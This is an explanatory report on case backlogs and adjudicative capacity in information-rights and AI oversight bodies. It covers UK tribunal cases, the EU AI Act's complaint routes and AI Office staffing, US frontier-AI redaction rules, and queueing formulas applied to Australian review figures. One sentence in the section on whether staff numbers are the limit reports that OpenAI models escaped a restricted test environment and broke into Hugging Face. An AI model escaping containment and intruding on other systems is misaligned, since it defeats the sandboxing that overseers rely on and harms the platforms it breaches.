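# Backlogs and decision-making capacity in AI oversight bodies

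## What review bodies do, and when capacity is the limit

Many laws let people demand information from an organisation or complain about what it has done. Oversight bodies settle the resulting disputes. They are public authorities that supervise compliance with a law and receive complaints or reports under it, such as freedom-of-information commissioners, data-protection authorities and the bodies now starting to enforce AI law. An oversight body's adjudicative capacity is the number of cases it can properly decide in a given period. When cases keep arriving faster than that, people wait longer, and some get an answer too late for it to be useful.

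One British case shows how long review can take. Between February and December 2022 Steve Sanders sent 32 information requests to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles disputes between consumers and financial firms and had dismissed his complaint about the insurer AXA. The Service refused all 32 as vexatious, a legal term for a manifestly unjustified or improper use of the right to information. The Information Commissioner, then the UK regulator for both freedom of information and data protection, agreed with the refusal on 21 November 2023, and Sanders appealed on 19 December. A tribunal heard him on 9 September 2025 and ruled against him on 31 March 2026, more than two years after the appeal and nearly seven months after the hearing. The First-tier Tribunal's *Steve Sanders v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) begins with an unreserved apology from the panel for the time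 it took.

The panel attributed the delay to unexpected personal difficulties of the judge drafting the reasons, not to a heavy caseload. It did not explain the 20 months between appeal and hearing, though the parties were responsible for some of that time. Sanders was still amending his grounds in September 2024, by which time they ran to 49 pages. The Service was still filing submissions that October, and the main bundle of papers came to 1,232 pages. The case shows how long a dispute can last, but it is poor evidence that the tribunal had too few judges.

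### Disclosure regimes and complaint regimes

Sanders was using a disclosure regime, in which someone asks for information, the holder refuses, and the requester seeks review. The reviewer has a fairly narrow question to answer, which is whether the holder had to release the information. In a complaint regime, someone alleges that an organisation has broken a rule and asks an authority to act. Data protection law and the complaint routes in the EU's AI Act work this way. The authority may have to find out what happened, judge whether it was unlawful and choose a response.

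In the UK, one regulator handles both freedom-of-information and data-protection complaints, but it has quite different duties for each. Section 50 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* obliges it to make a decision on a freedom-of-information complaint, with four exceptions, none of which is a shortage of staff: the complainant has not used the authority's own complaints procedure, has delayed unduly, is being frivolous or vexatious, or has withdrawn or abandoned the application. On a data-protection complaint, the regulator must take appropriate steps and tell the complainant the outcome, but under section 165 of the Data Protection Act 2018, headed *Complaints by data subjects* (2018), it need investigate only "to the extent appropriate".

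In *Delo -v- Information Commissioner* (2023), the Court of Appeal settled how much that phrase allows. Ben Delo had asked Wise Payments, a financial firm he had an account with, for his personal data. Wise withheld much of it. The Commissioner read the correspondence, told Delo that Wise had probably complied, and closed the matter. Delo challenged that response in court and separately sued Wise, which handed over the data before the High Court heard the challenge. The judges ruled on the point anyway because of its public importance. Panopticon's *Delo* (2023) reports that Lord Justice Warby held that the Commissioner must give every complainant an outcome but need not rule on who was right, and may take its limited resources into account. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* quotes him as saying the Commissioner has a "broad discretion" over whether and how far to investigate.

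Parliament has since repealed two of the provisions Warby interpreted. Since 19 June 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, section 165 has been the only source of the right to complain. It still includes the words "to the extent appropriate", so his reasoning probably holds.

Delo's dispute was about access to information, but it went through a complaint regime. The regimes differ in the duty that the law places on the reviewing authority, whatever the subject of the dispute. They also differ in what people can do when the regulator is slow. Section 56 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* rules out a civil claim for breach of the Act, so a requester waiting for the regulator cannot sue the authority for the information instead. A data-protection complainant can sue the organisation directly, and Warby treated this as a reason to let the regulator stop early. The regulator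 itself tells complainants about this option. In *John Evans v Information Commissioner*, its letter told Evans that he could take his own case to court whatever it decided. However, a lawsuit takes money and effort, and complaints to a regulator exist partly for people who cannot spare either.

### The levels of review in the UK

A dispute starts with the organisation that holds the information or is accused of the breach. A public authority must answer a request within 20 working days, a limit that the First-tier Tribunal's *Bristol City Council v Information Commissioner* (2025) quotes from section 10 of the Act. If it refuses, the requester can usually ask for an internal review, in which the same authority reconsiders its decision. Sanders's requests went through three such reviews, and all three confirmed the refusal. Internal review requires no work from the regulator, which can turn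 away anyone who has skipped it.

Data protection now has a similar step. Since June 2026, an organisation that receives a complaint about its use of personal data must acknowledge it within 30 days and report the outcome without undue delay, under the section reproduced in *Data protection and privacy*. The law does not require people to complain to the organisation first, but according to the law firm Linklaters, the regulator has said that in most cases it will consider a complaint only after they have done so.

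For most of the period the evidence covers, the regulator was the Information Commissioner, a single office-holder in whom the law vested every power. The Information Commission replaced the Commissioner on 30 September 2026. Its members decide collectively, and it has the same powers (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In a freedom-of-information case the regulator issues a decision notice. If the authority is in the wrong, the notice sets out what it must do and by when. The regulator can also demand information from the authority, or serve an enforcement notice if it finds that the authority has failed to comply with the Act. If the authority ignores a notice, the regulator can certify the failure to the High Court, which may treat it as contempt. In data protection the regulator can order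 changes and impose fines.

The First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of government, hears appeals against the regulator's decision notices. In both the Sanders and the Bristol case, a judge and two other members decided the appeal. Either side may appeal under section 57 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, and has 28 days to do so according to the government's guide *Information rights*. As well as checking the regulator's reasoning, the tribunal can hear new evidence, make its own findings of fact and look at the withheld material. Under section 58 of the Act, it must allow the appeal or substitute a different notice if the regulator got the law wrong or should have used its discretion differently. Otherwise it must dismiss the appeal.

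An appeal by the authority also suspends the part of the notice it affects. A requester can therefore win before the regulator and still receive nothing until the tribunal has finished, so tribunal delays harm requesters much more than authorities.

Data-protection complainants get far less from the tribunal. Under section 166 of the 2018 Act, they can ask it to make the regulator take appropriate steps, or report on progress if three months have passed without news. They cannot ask it to rule that the regulator reached the wrong answer. Brick Court Chambers' *Upper Tribunal clarifies powers to require the Information Commissioner* (2021) describes a ruling that confines section 166 to procedural defects. The tribunals have continued to read it that way. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Scope and Purpose of s166 of the Data Protection Act* (2025) reports one such case, in which Michael Guy Smith had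 complained about the regulator's own record-keeping. An organisation that receives a fine, by contrast, can appeal against it.

The Upper Tribunal, whose judges include High Court judges, hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal on points of law. An appellant needs permission and must ask the First-tier Tribunal for it first, according to the Upper Tribunal's *Application for Permission to Appeal and Notice of Appeal* (2023). Regulators also need permission, and in the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v The Secretary of State for Health* (2025), Judge Wikeley refused it to the Commissioner five days after the hearing.

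The Upper Tribunal decides narrow questions, but its answers can bind everyone below it. In *Keith Kennaugh v The Information Commissioner* (2026), an authority had not replied to a request at all because it considered the request vexatious. Judge Markus found that the regulator and the First-tier Tribunal had to decide whether the request really was vexatious, and that the First-tier Tribunal had done so without legal error.

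From there a case can go to the Court of Appeal, again only with permission, as the Legal Action Group notes. Few disputes need to go that far, but those that do can take years. The leading case on vexatious requests, which the Sanders panel applied, was decided by the Upper Tribunal in 2012 and by the Court of Appeal in 2015. Delo reached the same court through judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully.

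### Counting cases

Every level in this chain has its own queue, and the same few terms describe them all. Intake is the number of new cases a body receives in a period. Disposals are the cases it closes in that period, whether it decided, returned or rejected them or the complainant withdrew. Only some disposals are merits decisions, which rule on whether the complainant was right. The regulator closed Delo's complaint without a merits decision, since it said only that Wise had probably complied. Pending cases are all those open on a given date, and the backlog is the part of them that has passed a legal deadline or the body's own time target.

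People often use "backlog" for all open cases, which makes a busy office look like a failing one. A case that arrived yesterday is pending but not overdue. In the Bristol case, the Commissioner used the word in the strict sense, for requests that the council had not answered by the legal deadline.

Figures from different levels of review are also hard to combine. Sanders's 32 requests became three internal reviews, then one decision notice, then one appeal. An authority that counts requests would therefore record 32 cases for a dispute that a tribunal counts as one appeal.

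### A test for the binding constraint

A review body can be slow or ineffective for reasons that have little to do with the size of its staff. Capacity is the binding constraint if adding decision-makers, with nothing else changed, would change outcomes, while relaxing any other limit would not. Outcomes include timing, because a ruling may be worth far more to the person who receives it if it comes two years earlier.

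More judges might have brought Sanders's hearing forward. But much of what he wanted was a finding about how AXA and the Ombudsman Service had treated him, and the panel had no jurisdiction over that, however many judges it had. Ministers can also overrule some decisions after they are made, which extra caseworkers would not prevent. Under section 53 of the Freedom of Information Act, a cabinet minister or the Attorney General can cancel certain decision notices against government departments by signing a certificate within 20 working days.

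Access to evidence is a separate limit. The regulator can compel an authority to supply information, but not its lawyers' advice about its duties under the Act, and the authority may withhold the information while it appeals against the demand. In data protection cases, the regulator has been able since 5 February 2026 to require current and former staff of an organisation under suspicion to attend an interview.

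Another power that took effect the same day lets the regulator make an organisation commission and pay for a report from an approved specialist. The organisation nominates the specialist, but the regulator can reject the choice and appoint someone else. The regulator gets technical expertise without having to hire for it, though its staff still have to read the report and act on it.

A regulator may also act rarely because it lacks the political will. *Reset the ICO*, by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, accuses the regulator of preferring weak reprimands to fines and of being too friendly to government. It notes that in 2024 the regulator took "regulatory action" in one case out of 25,582 complaints. If the group is right about the cause, more staff would mostly produce more reprimands. But the low rate could also be due to other causes, such as too few investigators or a large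 share of minor complaints, and the ratio alone can't show which. It helps to know where files are delayed, since a file that sits unopened for months suggests a shortage of staff, while one that waits on an organisation's reply suggests a problem with evidence.

A staff shortage also shows up differently in the two regimes. A regulator that must decide every freedom-of-information complaint will keep requesters waiting if it has too few people. With data-protection complaints, it can use the discretion that Delo confirmed to investigate less thoroughly and close them on time. A complaint body with no backlog may therefore still have too little capacity, and the shortage would show in how thoroughly it investigates.

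Finally, the shortage of capacity may be outside the review body. When the Commissioner ordered Bristol City Council to clear its overdue requests, the council appealed, arguing that it had used its limited resources to answer newer requests on time, as it believed the Commissioner had asked. The tribunal dismissed the appeal in August 2025. With more staff, the Commissioner could have issued the order sooner, but the council would still have needed people to answer the requests. Faster decisions by the Commissioner can also shift the backlog to the tribunal, since every decision notice carries a right of appeal there.

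## Who hears complaints about AI, and with what staff

Britain's information regulator has handled freedom-of-information cases for two decades, while the authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act have had only a few months' experience. The Act, a 2024 law, sets rules for AI according to the risk it poses. Enforcement of much of it began on 2 August 2026, and three kinds of body share the work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. It also supervises some of those products, which the Act calls AI systems. National market surveillance authorities supervise the other systems, except those used by the EU's own institutions, which the European Data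 Protection Supervisor oversees.

### Five routes and who must answer

Article 85 gives any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act a general right to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, whether or not the breach affected them. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under procedures that it sets up itself, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024). The article sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the authority to rule on the complaint. The right remained in the Act after the amendments of July 2026, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows.

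People can use a web form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, to file complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises. Complainants must identify themselves, name the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged breach in detail. They get a reference number, and the Office promises to tell them if the matter is outside its remit. With their consent, it may pass the complaint to a national authority. The Commission's description of the tool gives no deadline for any further reply.

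Article 89 gives a separate right of complaint to downstream providers, which are companies that build their own products on someone else's general-purpose model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* gives the example of an advertising technology firm that builds a copywriting assistant this way. The model's provider must give the firm technical documentation, and the firm can complain to the AI Office if it doesn't get it. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions at issue and the reasons for alleging a breach, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The firm emails a signed form and again receives a reference number but no date for a decision, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

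Firms may hesitate to use this channel. According to PPC Land, the complainant's name goes into a file that the Commission keeps for ten years after closing it, and the model provider can read the file to defend itself. A small company would therefore be complaining openly about a supplier it depends on.

Neither form lets a member of the public complain that a developer has skipped the safety evaluations for its most advanced model. The Complaint Tool excludes alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers, and the Article 89 form is only for downstream providers. A letter might still have some effect. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports a Commission official's assurance that the Office will monitor citizens' concerns. But nobody would have to register the letter as a complaint.

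Article 90 of the AI Act lets a panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's category for the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. The Commission has recruited 60 specialists to the panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel*. Under Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 votes on a full panel. The Commission "may" then use its investigative powers, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*, and has no deadline for deciding whether to do so. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces a passage of the Act's preamble that goes further, under which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals help courts interpret EU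 law and don't create duties of their own.

Under Article 86, people can ask an organisation to explain a decision that relied on a high-risk AI system and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. High-risk systems include many that employers use in recruitment and lenders use to judge credit. The article sets no time limit and does not specify a reviewer (European Commission, *Article 86*). Someone who gets no explanation could complain to an authority under Article 85, which covers any breach of the Act, but the authority would not have to give them a ruling. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation that arrives after a job has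 been filled does little to help a rejected applicant do that.

The whistleblower channel is the only route with a timetable. Through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously to the AI Office, track the report and answer questions. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected them against retaliation. The Office undertakes to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. It should then give feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). But this feedback concerns what the Office did with the report, so the Office could give it on time without deciding whether the provider broke the law.

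| Route | Who may file | Who receives it | Date for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint, Article 85 | Any person or organisation | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | None in the Act |
| Complaint, Article 89 | Downstream providers | AI Office | None in the Act |
| Alert, Article 90 | Scientific panel, by majority | AI Office | None in the Act |
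| Request for explanation, Article 86 | Person affected by a decision | Organisation that made the decision | None in the Act |
| Whistleblower report | People professionally connected to a provider | AI Office | Feedback in three months, exceptionally six |

### Complaints that need no decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, treats complainants better than the AI Act does. Under Article 77, the authority must tell them about the progress and outcome of their complaint. Under Article 78, they can go to court against a binding decision that concerns them, or if the authority does not handle the complaint or gives them no news for three months. The authority must produce an outcome, though it may be a limited one, as Delo found under the British version of these rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes the AI Act's rights as limited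 in comparison. The AI Act is more generous only in who may complain, since a GDPR complaint has to concern the complainant's own data.

An authority with neither a legal deadline nor a target of its own can have no late cases, and so no backlog. Suppose one authority reads 500 complaints and acts on the ten most serious, while another leaves 500 unopened. Both would report a backlog of zero, and most complainants to either would hear nothing. Under Article 85, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an authority is overloaded or has considered the complaints and chosen not to act. An overloaded data-protection authority would face lawsuits after three months, and its annual report would show the unfinished cases.

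Each authority writes its own complaint procedures and could include deadlines in them, and national administrative law may also impose deadlines. People can complain about the AI Office to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU institutions, and the Commission's privacy statement for the downstream channel anticipates such complaints. Authorities must also report to the Commission every year, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. These reports could include complaint counts.

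The European Commission's *Recital 170* also leaves other legal remedies in place. Someone whose complaint about an AI system involves their own personal data can make a GDPR complaint about the same facts and get an outcome. Well-advised complainants will probably do so, which would add to data-protection authorities' rising caseloads and keep the number of complaints recorded under the AI Act low.

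### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law amending the Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026. Under the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), stand-alone systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and systems that serve as safety components in products under EU sectoral law must comply from 2 August 2028.

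Many of the decisions people are most likely to dispute, such as job rejections, fall in the high-risk category. Until the rules for that category apply, a complaint that a hiring tool breaches them has no legal basis. The right to an explanation depends on the same category, so few people are likely to have used it yet.

People can already complain about prohibited practices and transparency. Two more rules took effect on 2 December 2026, and ordinary people can recognise breaches of both. One bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The other requires older systems, whose grace period has ended, to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. These rules may well lead to complaints sooner than any in the high-risk chapter.

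The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more to supervise. The Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and over AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook, YouTube, Google Search, TikTok and LinkedIn. According to PPC Land, complaints about these platforms' ranking and advertising tools now go to one office rather than 27 national ones. National authorities still supervise companies that only advertise on a platform, as well as several areas including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the administration of justice.

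The Commission must give the AI Office, which is one of its own departments, enough people, money and technical resources to act effectively and "within reasonable timeframes". Nobody has specified how long a reasonable timeframe is. A complainant could cite the Commission's duty to the Ombudsman, but it doesn't entitle anyone to an answer in a particular case.

The European Commission's *Article 70* places a similar duty on member states towards their own authorities. They must provide enough permanent staff with expertise in areas including AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Every two years they must report to the Commission on the authorities' money and staff, with an assessment of whether these are adequate. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025, so the next are due in August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules begin. The article does not require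 anyone to publish the reports.

### The people available

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that called for firm enforcement, put the number of people working on enforcement at only about 35. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40. These counts cover different teams and dates, but all of them suggest that most of the Office's staff work on something other than enforcement.

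The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If the Office could fill them all and assigned them all to enforcement, its enforcement staff would roughly double. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a higher estimate from the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Christoph also expected the Office's wider competence under the Omnibus to worsen the shortage.

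Some member states had not yet designated an authority to staff. They had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test high-risk systems. By the Future of Life Institute's count of 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had clearly designated both. Twelve had gone part of the way, for example with a bill before parliament, and six had designated neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Progress since the deadline has been slow. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national plans, found that in the week before the deadline, 13 states had still not announced their choices. It attributed the delays to disputes over which body should get which powers, slow legislation and, in Germany, an early election.

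Data-protection authorities are a natural choice to hear complaints about AI, since they already handle complaints from the public, but governments have mostly given them supporting roles. Among the nine states with clear designations, the institute lists a data-protection authority as a market surveillance authority only in Denmark and Malta, and another body leads in both. Draft laws in the Netherlands, Slovakia and Luxembourg would also give them a role, but only Luxembourg's would make the data-protection authority the main authority. These figures are minimums, because the institute does not fully list the many bodies that share the work in Finland, Ireland and Slovenia. Communications regulators lead more often, for example in Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia. They know the technology sector, but many will have less experience of individual complaints about unfair treatment.

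Every member state has named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77, such as equality bodies and data-protection authorities. These bodies can demand documents about high-risk systems and ask a market surveillance authority to test one, but they cannot request a test in a state that has not designated such an authority.

### Who decides whether a redaction is justified

When a company publishes a document about advanced AI with parts removed, a reader may want to know whether it had to remove them. Freedom-of-information regulators settle similar disputes. Two American state laws require such documents about advanced AI, but neither gives readers a way to find out whether the removals were required.

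California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, along with a report on each new frontier model. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the full text for five years. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties. A reader who suspects that a company has removed too much can write to the Attorney General, who does not have to reply. The Act also exempts developers' safety reports to the state from California's public-records law, so the public cannot use that law to request them and seek review of a refusal.

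New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed "appropriate redactions" on grounds including trade secrets, public safety and privacy, but gave the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division access to a text with only the redactions that federal law requires. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The Act gives members of the public no right to sue, so they cannot challenge a redaction in New York either.

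A recent case shows what a reviewer would have to decide. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore reaches a conclusion that outsiders can only partly check. California's redaction rule covers documents that developers themselves publish to comply with the law, so it probably does not apply to an outside evaluator's report.

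Suppose it did, and a reader could appeal. The reviewer would first have to decide which legal ground Anthropic's reason falls under. Information that helps competitors may be a trade secret, and the reviewer would then have to decide whether it has value because others don't know it. The reason could also be public safety, on the view that faster progress at other companies is dangerous. The reviewer would then need to predict what those companies would do with the information.

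Next, the reviewer would have to check whether each redaction was necessary. For example, a range might serve readers nearly as well as an exact figure while helping rivals much less. Checking this requires access to the full text and enough knowledge of AI research to judge which details would help rivals. Many of the people with that knowledge work for Anthropic or its competitors. The final question is whether the public's interest in the evidence could outweigh a valid reason for secrecy. British freedom-of-information law requires this test for trade secrets, but SB 53 does not.

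Few companies publish such documents, so a body that reviewed redactions would have few cases, but they would be difficult. Hiring more ordinary caseworkers would do little to speed up its work.

The EU's nearest equivalent is a downstream provider's complaint that a model's provider has supplied too little documentation, which also depends on what a company may withhold. Secrecy would continue during an investigation, since the Commission's draft procedural rules would let companies see the case file only through outside advisers (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

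### Whether staff numbers are the limit

Headcounts are weaker evidence than they seem that staffing is the main constraint under the AI Act. Four months after enforcement began, neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have published the number of complaints it has received. There may be very few, or the authorities may not be releasing the figures. Because the authorities are not required to issue decisions on complaints, there is little else to measure.

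The AI Office's known work so far has been on its own initiative. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Few companies make the most capable models, so Touzet advised the Office to concentrate its small staff on them. With 35 staff, the Office could examine each company in some depth.

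Legal gaps and compliance deadlines would prevent enforcement in some cases, however many staff were available. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The EU AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the breach, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which cites a New York Times investigation. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

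A shortage of experts may also come before a general shortage of staff. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators who can assess the most advanced models as even thinner than the unit that supervises those models. The Act lets the Office appoint members of the scientific panel to carry out evaluations, which should help, though the panel had only just held its first meeting when enforcement began.

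The limit may also be political. According to the New York Times investigation, the Commission's leaders were still undecided about tougher rules because acting alone could hurt Europe economically and diplomatically. The Office says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini. That preference could reflect either a staff shortage or caution, since dialogues take less work and cause less conflict than formal investigations.

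Staff numbers do matter for the work that the Office starts itself. Someone has to read the answers to its information requests and decide which ones call for an evaluation. If nobody has time, the Office will open fewer cases, and no visible backlog will form. The draft procedural rules would also lessen the consequences of delay, because the only time limit on the Commission's fines would be one it could restart. Rijo reports that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and that any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years.

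States that have not designated an authority first need their government or parliament to do so, since they have no body to add staff to. The AI Office's powers and expertise look more likely than its staff numbers to limit what it can do in the largest cases. It is too early to say whether staff numbers will limit the handling of complaints from the public, and the position could change quickly. The European Data Protection Supervisor received 2,725 complaints in 2025, nearly five times as many as the year before, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. If the AI Office's Complaint Tool drew as many, the Office's 35 or so enforcement staff would each have about 78 a year on top of their investigations, although most might need only a short reply saying the matter was outside the Office's remit.

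## How a backlog forms and how it is measured

Whether 78 complaints a year would be too many for one official depends on how long each takes and how many are already waiting. For every oversight body, the number of cases pending at the end of a period equals the number pending at the start, plus intake, minus disposals. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, starts from the same relation. The textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) defines queue length as all arrivals so far minus all departures. The relation always holds, so published figures that don't fit it contain an error or a later correction.

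A backlog grows whenever intake exceeds disposals and shrinks only when disposals exceed intake. Courts track this with the clearance rate, which is disposals as a percentage of intake. *CourTools Measure 2*, a guide from the US National Center for State Courts, recommends a rate of 100% or higher. At exactly 100%, the backlog stays the same size, so a court could meet the recommendation without ever clearing a three-year backlog.

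### From a number of cases to a length of wait

Clearance time is the number of pending cases divided by the number closed per period. A body with 1,000 pending cases has a clearance time of one month if it closes 1,000 a month, and 20 months if it closes 50. CEPEJ (2020), the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, uses the same measure for courts and calls it "calculated disposition time". It describes the result as a theoretical estimate, not a measurement of how long proceedings last.

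Clearance time equals the wait of a newly filed case if the body takes cases in the order they arrived and keeps closing them at the same rate. Future intake does not affect the new case's wait, because later cases join the queue behind it.

The other standard tool is Little's law, L = λW, which the American operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. L is the average number of pending cases, λ is the average intake per period and W is the average time a case stays open. If 80 cases arrive each month and stay open for three months on average, about 240 will be open at any time. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains that the law is true because an item in a queue is also waiting. Each day a case is open adds one to that day's count and one day to the total waiting time, so the daily counts add up to the total waiting time. The order in which the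 body takes cases does not affect the law.

The textbook form of Little's law assumes a steady state, in which averages don't change over time. Little shows that the law is also exact over any finite period, even if intake varies, but W then covers only the waiting within that period. In a steady state, intake equals disposals, so Little's law and clearance time give the same wait. When pending cases are rising, intake exceeds disposals, and dividing pending cases by intake underestimates the wait.

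### Why waits lengthen before a body is full

A body can have enough staff for its average intake and still keep people waiting. The simplest model treats the body as a single server that handles one case at a time, with random (Poisson) arrivals and random (exponential) handling times. The average time a case stays open is then W = 1/(μ − λ), where λ is the average number of cases that arrive in a period and μ is the average number the body can close. The table shows the results for a body that can close 100 cases a month.

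| Intake per month | Average time open | Average pending cases | Time to work off 20 extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 months | 4 | 1 month |
| 95 | 0.2 months | 19 | 4 months |
| 99 | 1 month | 99 | 20 months |

Cases stay open 20 times as long in the last row as in the first, although intake is less than a quarter higher. This happens because cases arrive unevenly and staff cannot save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. If a news story prompts 20 extra complaints, the body can clear them only with its spare capacity, which is 20 cases a month in the first row and one in the last.

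Cases of very different lengths make waits longer still. An approximation that the British mathematician John Kingman published in 1961 gives the average wait before work on a case starts:

wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × τ

Here ρ is intake as a share of capacity, and τ is the average handling time. The terms cₐ and cₛ are the standard deviations of the gaps between arrivals and of the handling times, each divided by its average. With 95 cases a month arriving at random, the wait is about 0.1 months if every case takes equally long, about 0.2 months if handling times vary as in the single-server model, and nearly 0.5 months if their standard deviation is twice the average. The body does the same amount of work in all three situations. Oversight bodies do receive very uneven cases, since an appeal with as much paperwork as Sanders's takes far more work than a dispute over an unanswered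 request, which may need only a letter to the authority.

Real bodies have many caseworkers, which changes the numbers. If 20 people each close five cases a month, a case takes about 0.2 months even when it doesn't have to wait in a queue. Waiting times still rise steeply near full capacity, so a government that funds a body for exactly its expected intake should expect long waits.

Once intake reaches capacity, there is no steady state and the formula no longer applies. If 110 cases arrive each month and the body closes 100, pending cases grow by 120 a year and the clearance time grows by 1.2 months a year while those rates last. Usually, some complainants withdraw or staff spend less time on each case. Either would slow the queue's growth without adding to the number of properly considered rulings.

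### A quarter at the Australian regulator

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) regulates freedom of information and privacy at federal level. People can ask it to review an agency's refusal to give them information or its failure to decide in time. According to the OAIC's *Caseload reports 2025-26*, 2,096 reviews were pending at the end of March 2026. Over the next three months the office received 817 and closed 500, which left 2,413. The clearance rate was 61%. At about 167 closures a month, the clearance time at the end of June was about 14.5 months.

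Dividing by intake instead of closures would have given 8.9 months. The finite-period version of Little's law gives an average of 2.3 months open between April and June for the 2,913 reviews that were open at some point in the quarter. This assumes that the number of open reviews rose evenly over the quarter. The figure is correct, but it leaves out waiting before April and after June, so it is no use to an applicant.

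If intake and closures stayed at these rates, the backlog would grow by 317 reviews a quarter and reach 3,681 by the end of June 2027. A new applicant would then face a clearance time of about 22 months. To cut the backlog to 1,000 in two years with the same intake, the OAIC would have to close about 994 reviews a quarter (817 to match intake and about 177 from the backlog), nearly twice as many as it did.

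These projections are a poor guide to what will happen because they assume current rates will continue, and the rates can change quickly. In April to June 2025 the OAIC closed about 774 reviews and received about 627. At those rates, the queue would have emptied in roughly three years. Instead, the number of pending reviews rose by 43% over the next 12 months. The office also doesn't take reviews strictly in order. In the first half of 2026 it prioritized several groups, including cases from 2020 and 2021 and cases where an agency had missed its deadline, so an individual's wait could be much shorter or longer than 14.5 months.

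### What the average time to close leaves out

The OAIC usually reports its speed as the average time to finalise a review. For the financial year up to the end of March 2026, the average was 7.2 months, and by the end of June it was 7.0. Between those dates, the number of reviews open for more than a year rose from 898 to 1,021.

Both figures are right. The average covers only reviews that the office has closed, so a review that has been open for four years does not count towards it until the day it closes. Of the 500 reviews closed between April and June, 383 dated from 2026 and were therefore less than six months old. Only 64 dated from 2022 to 2024. (The published table lists 462 closures for 2025, which cannot be right given a total of 500. The fall in open reviews from that year gives 53.)

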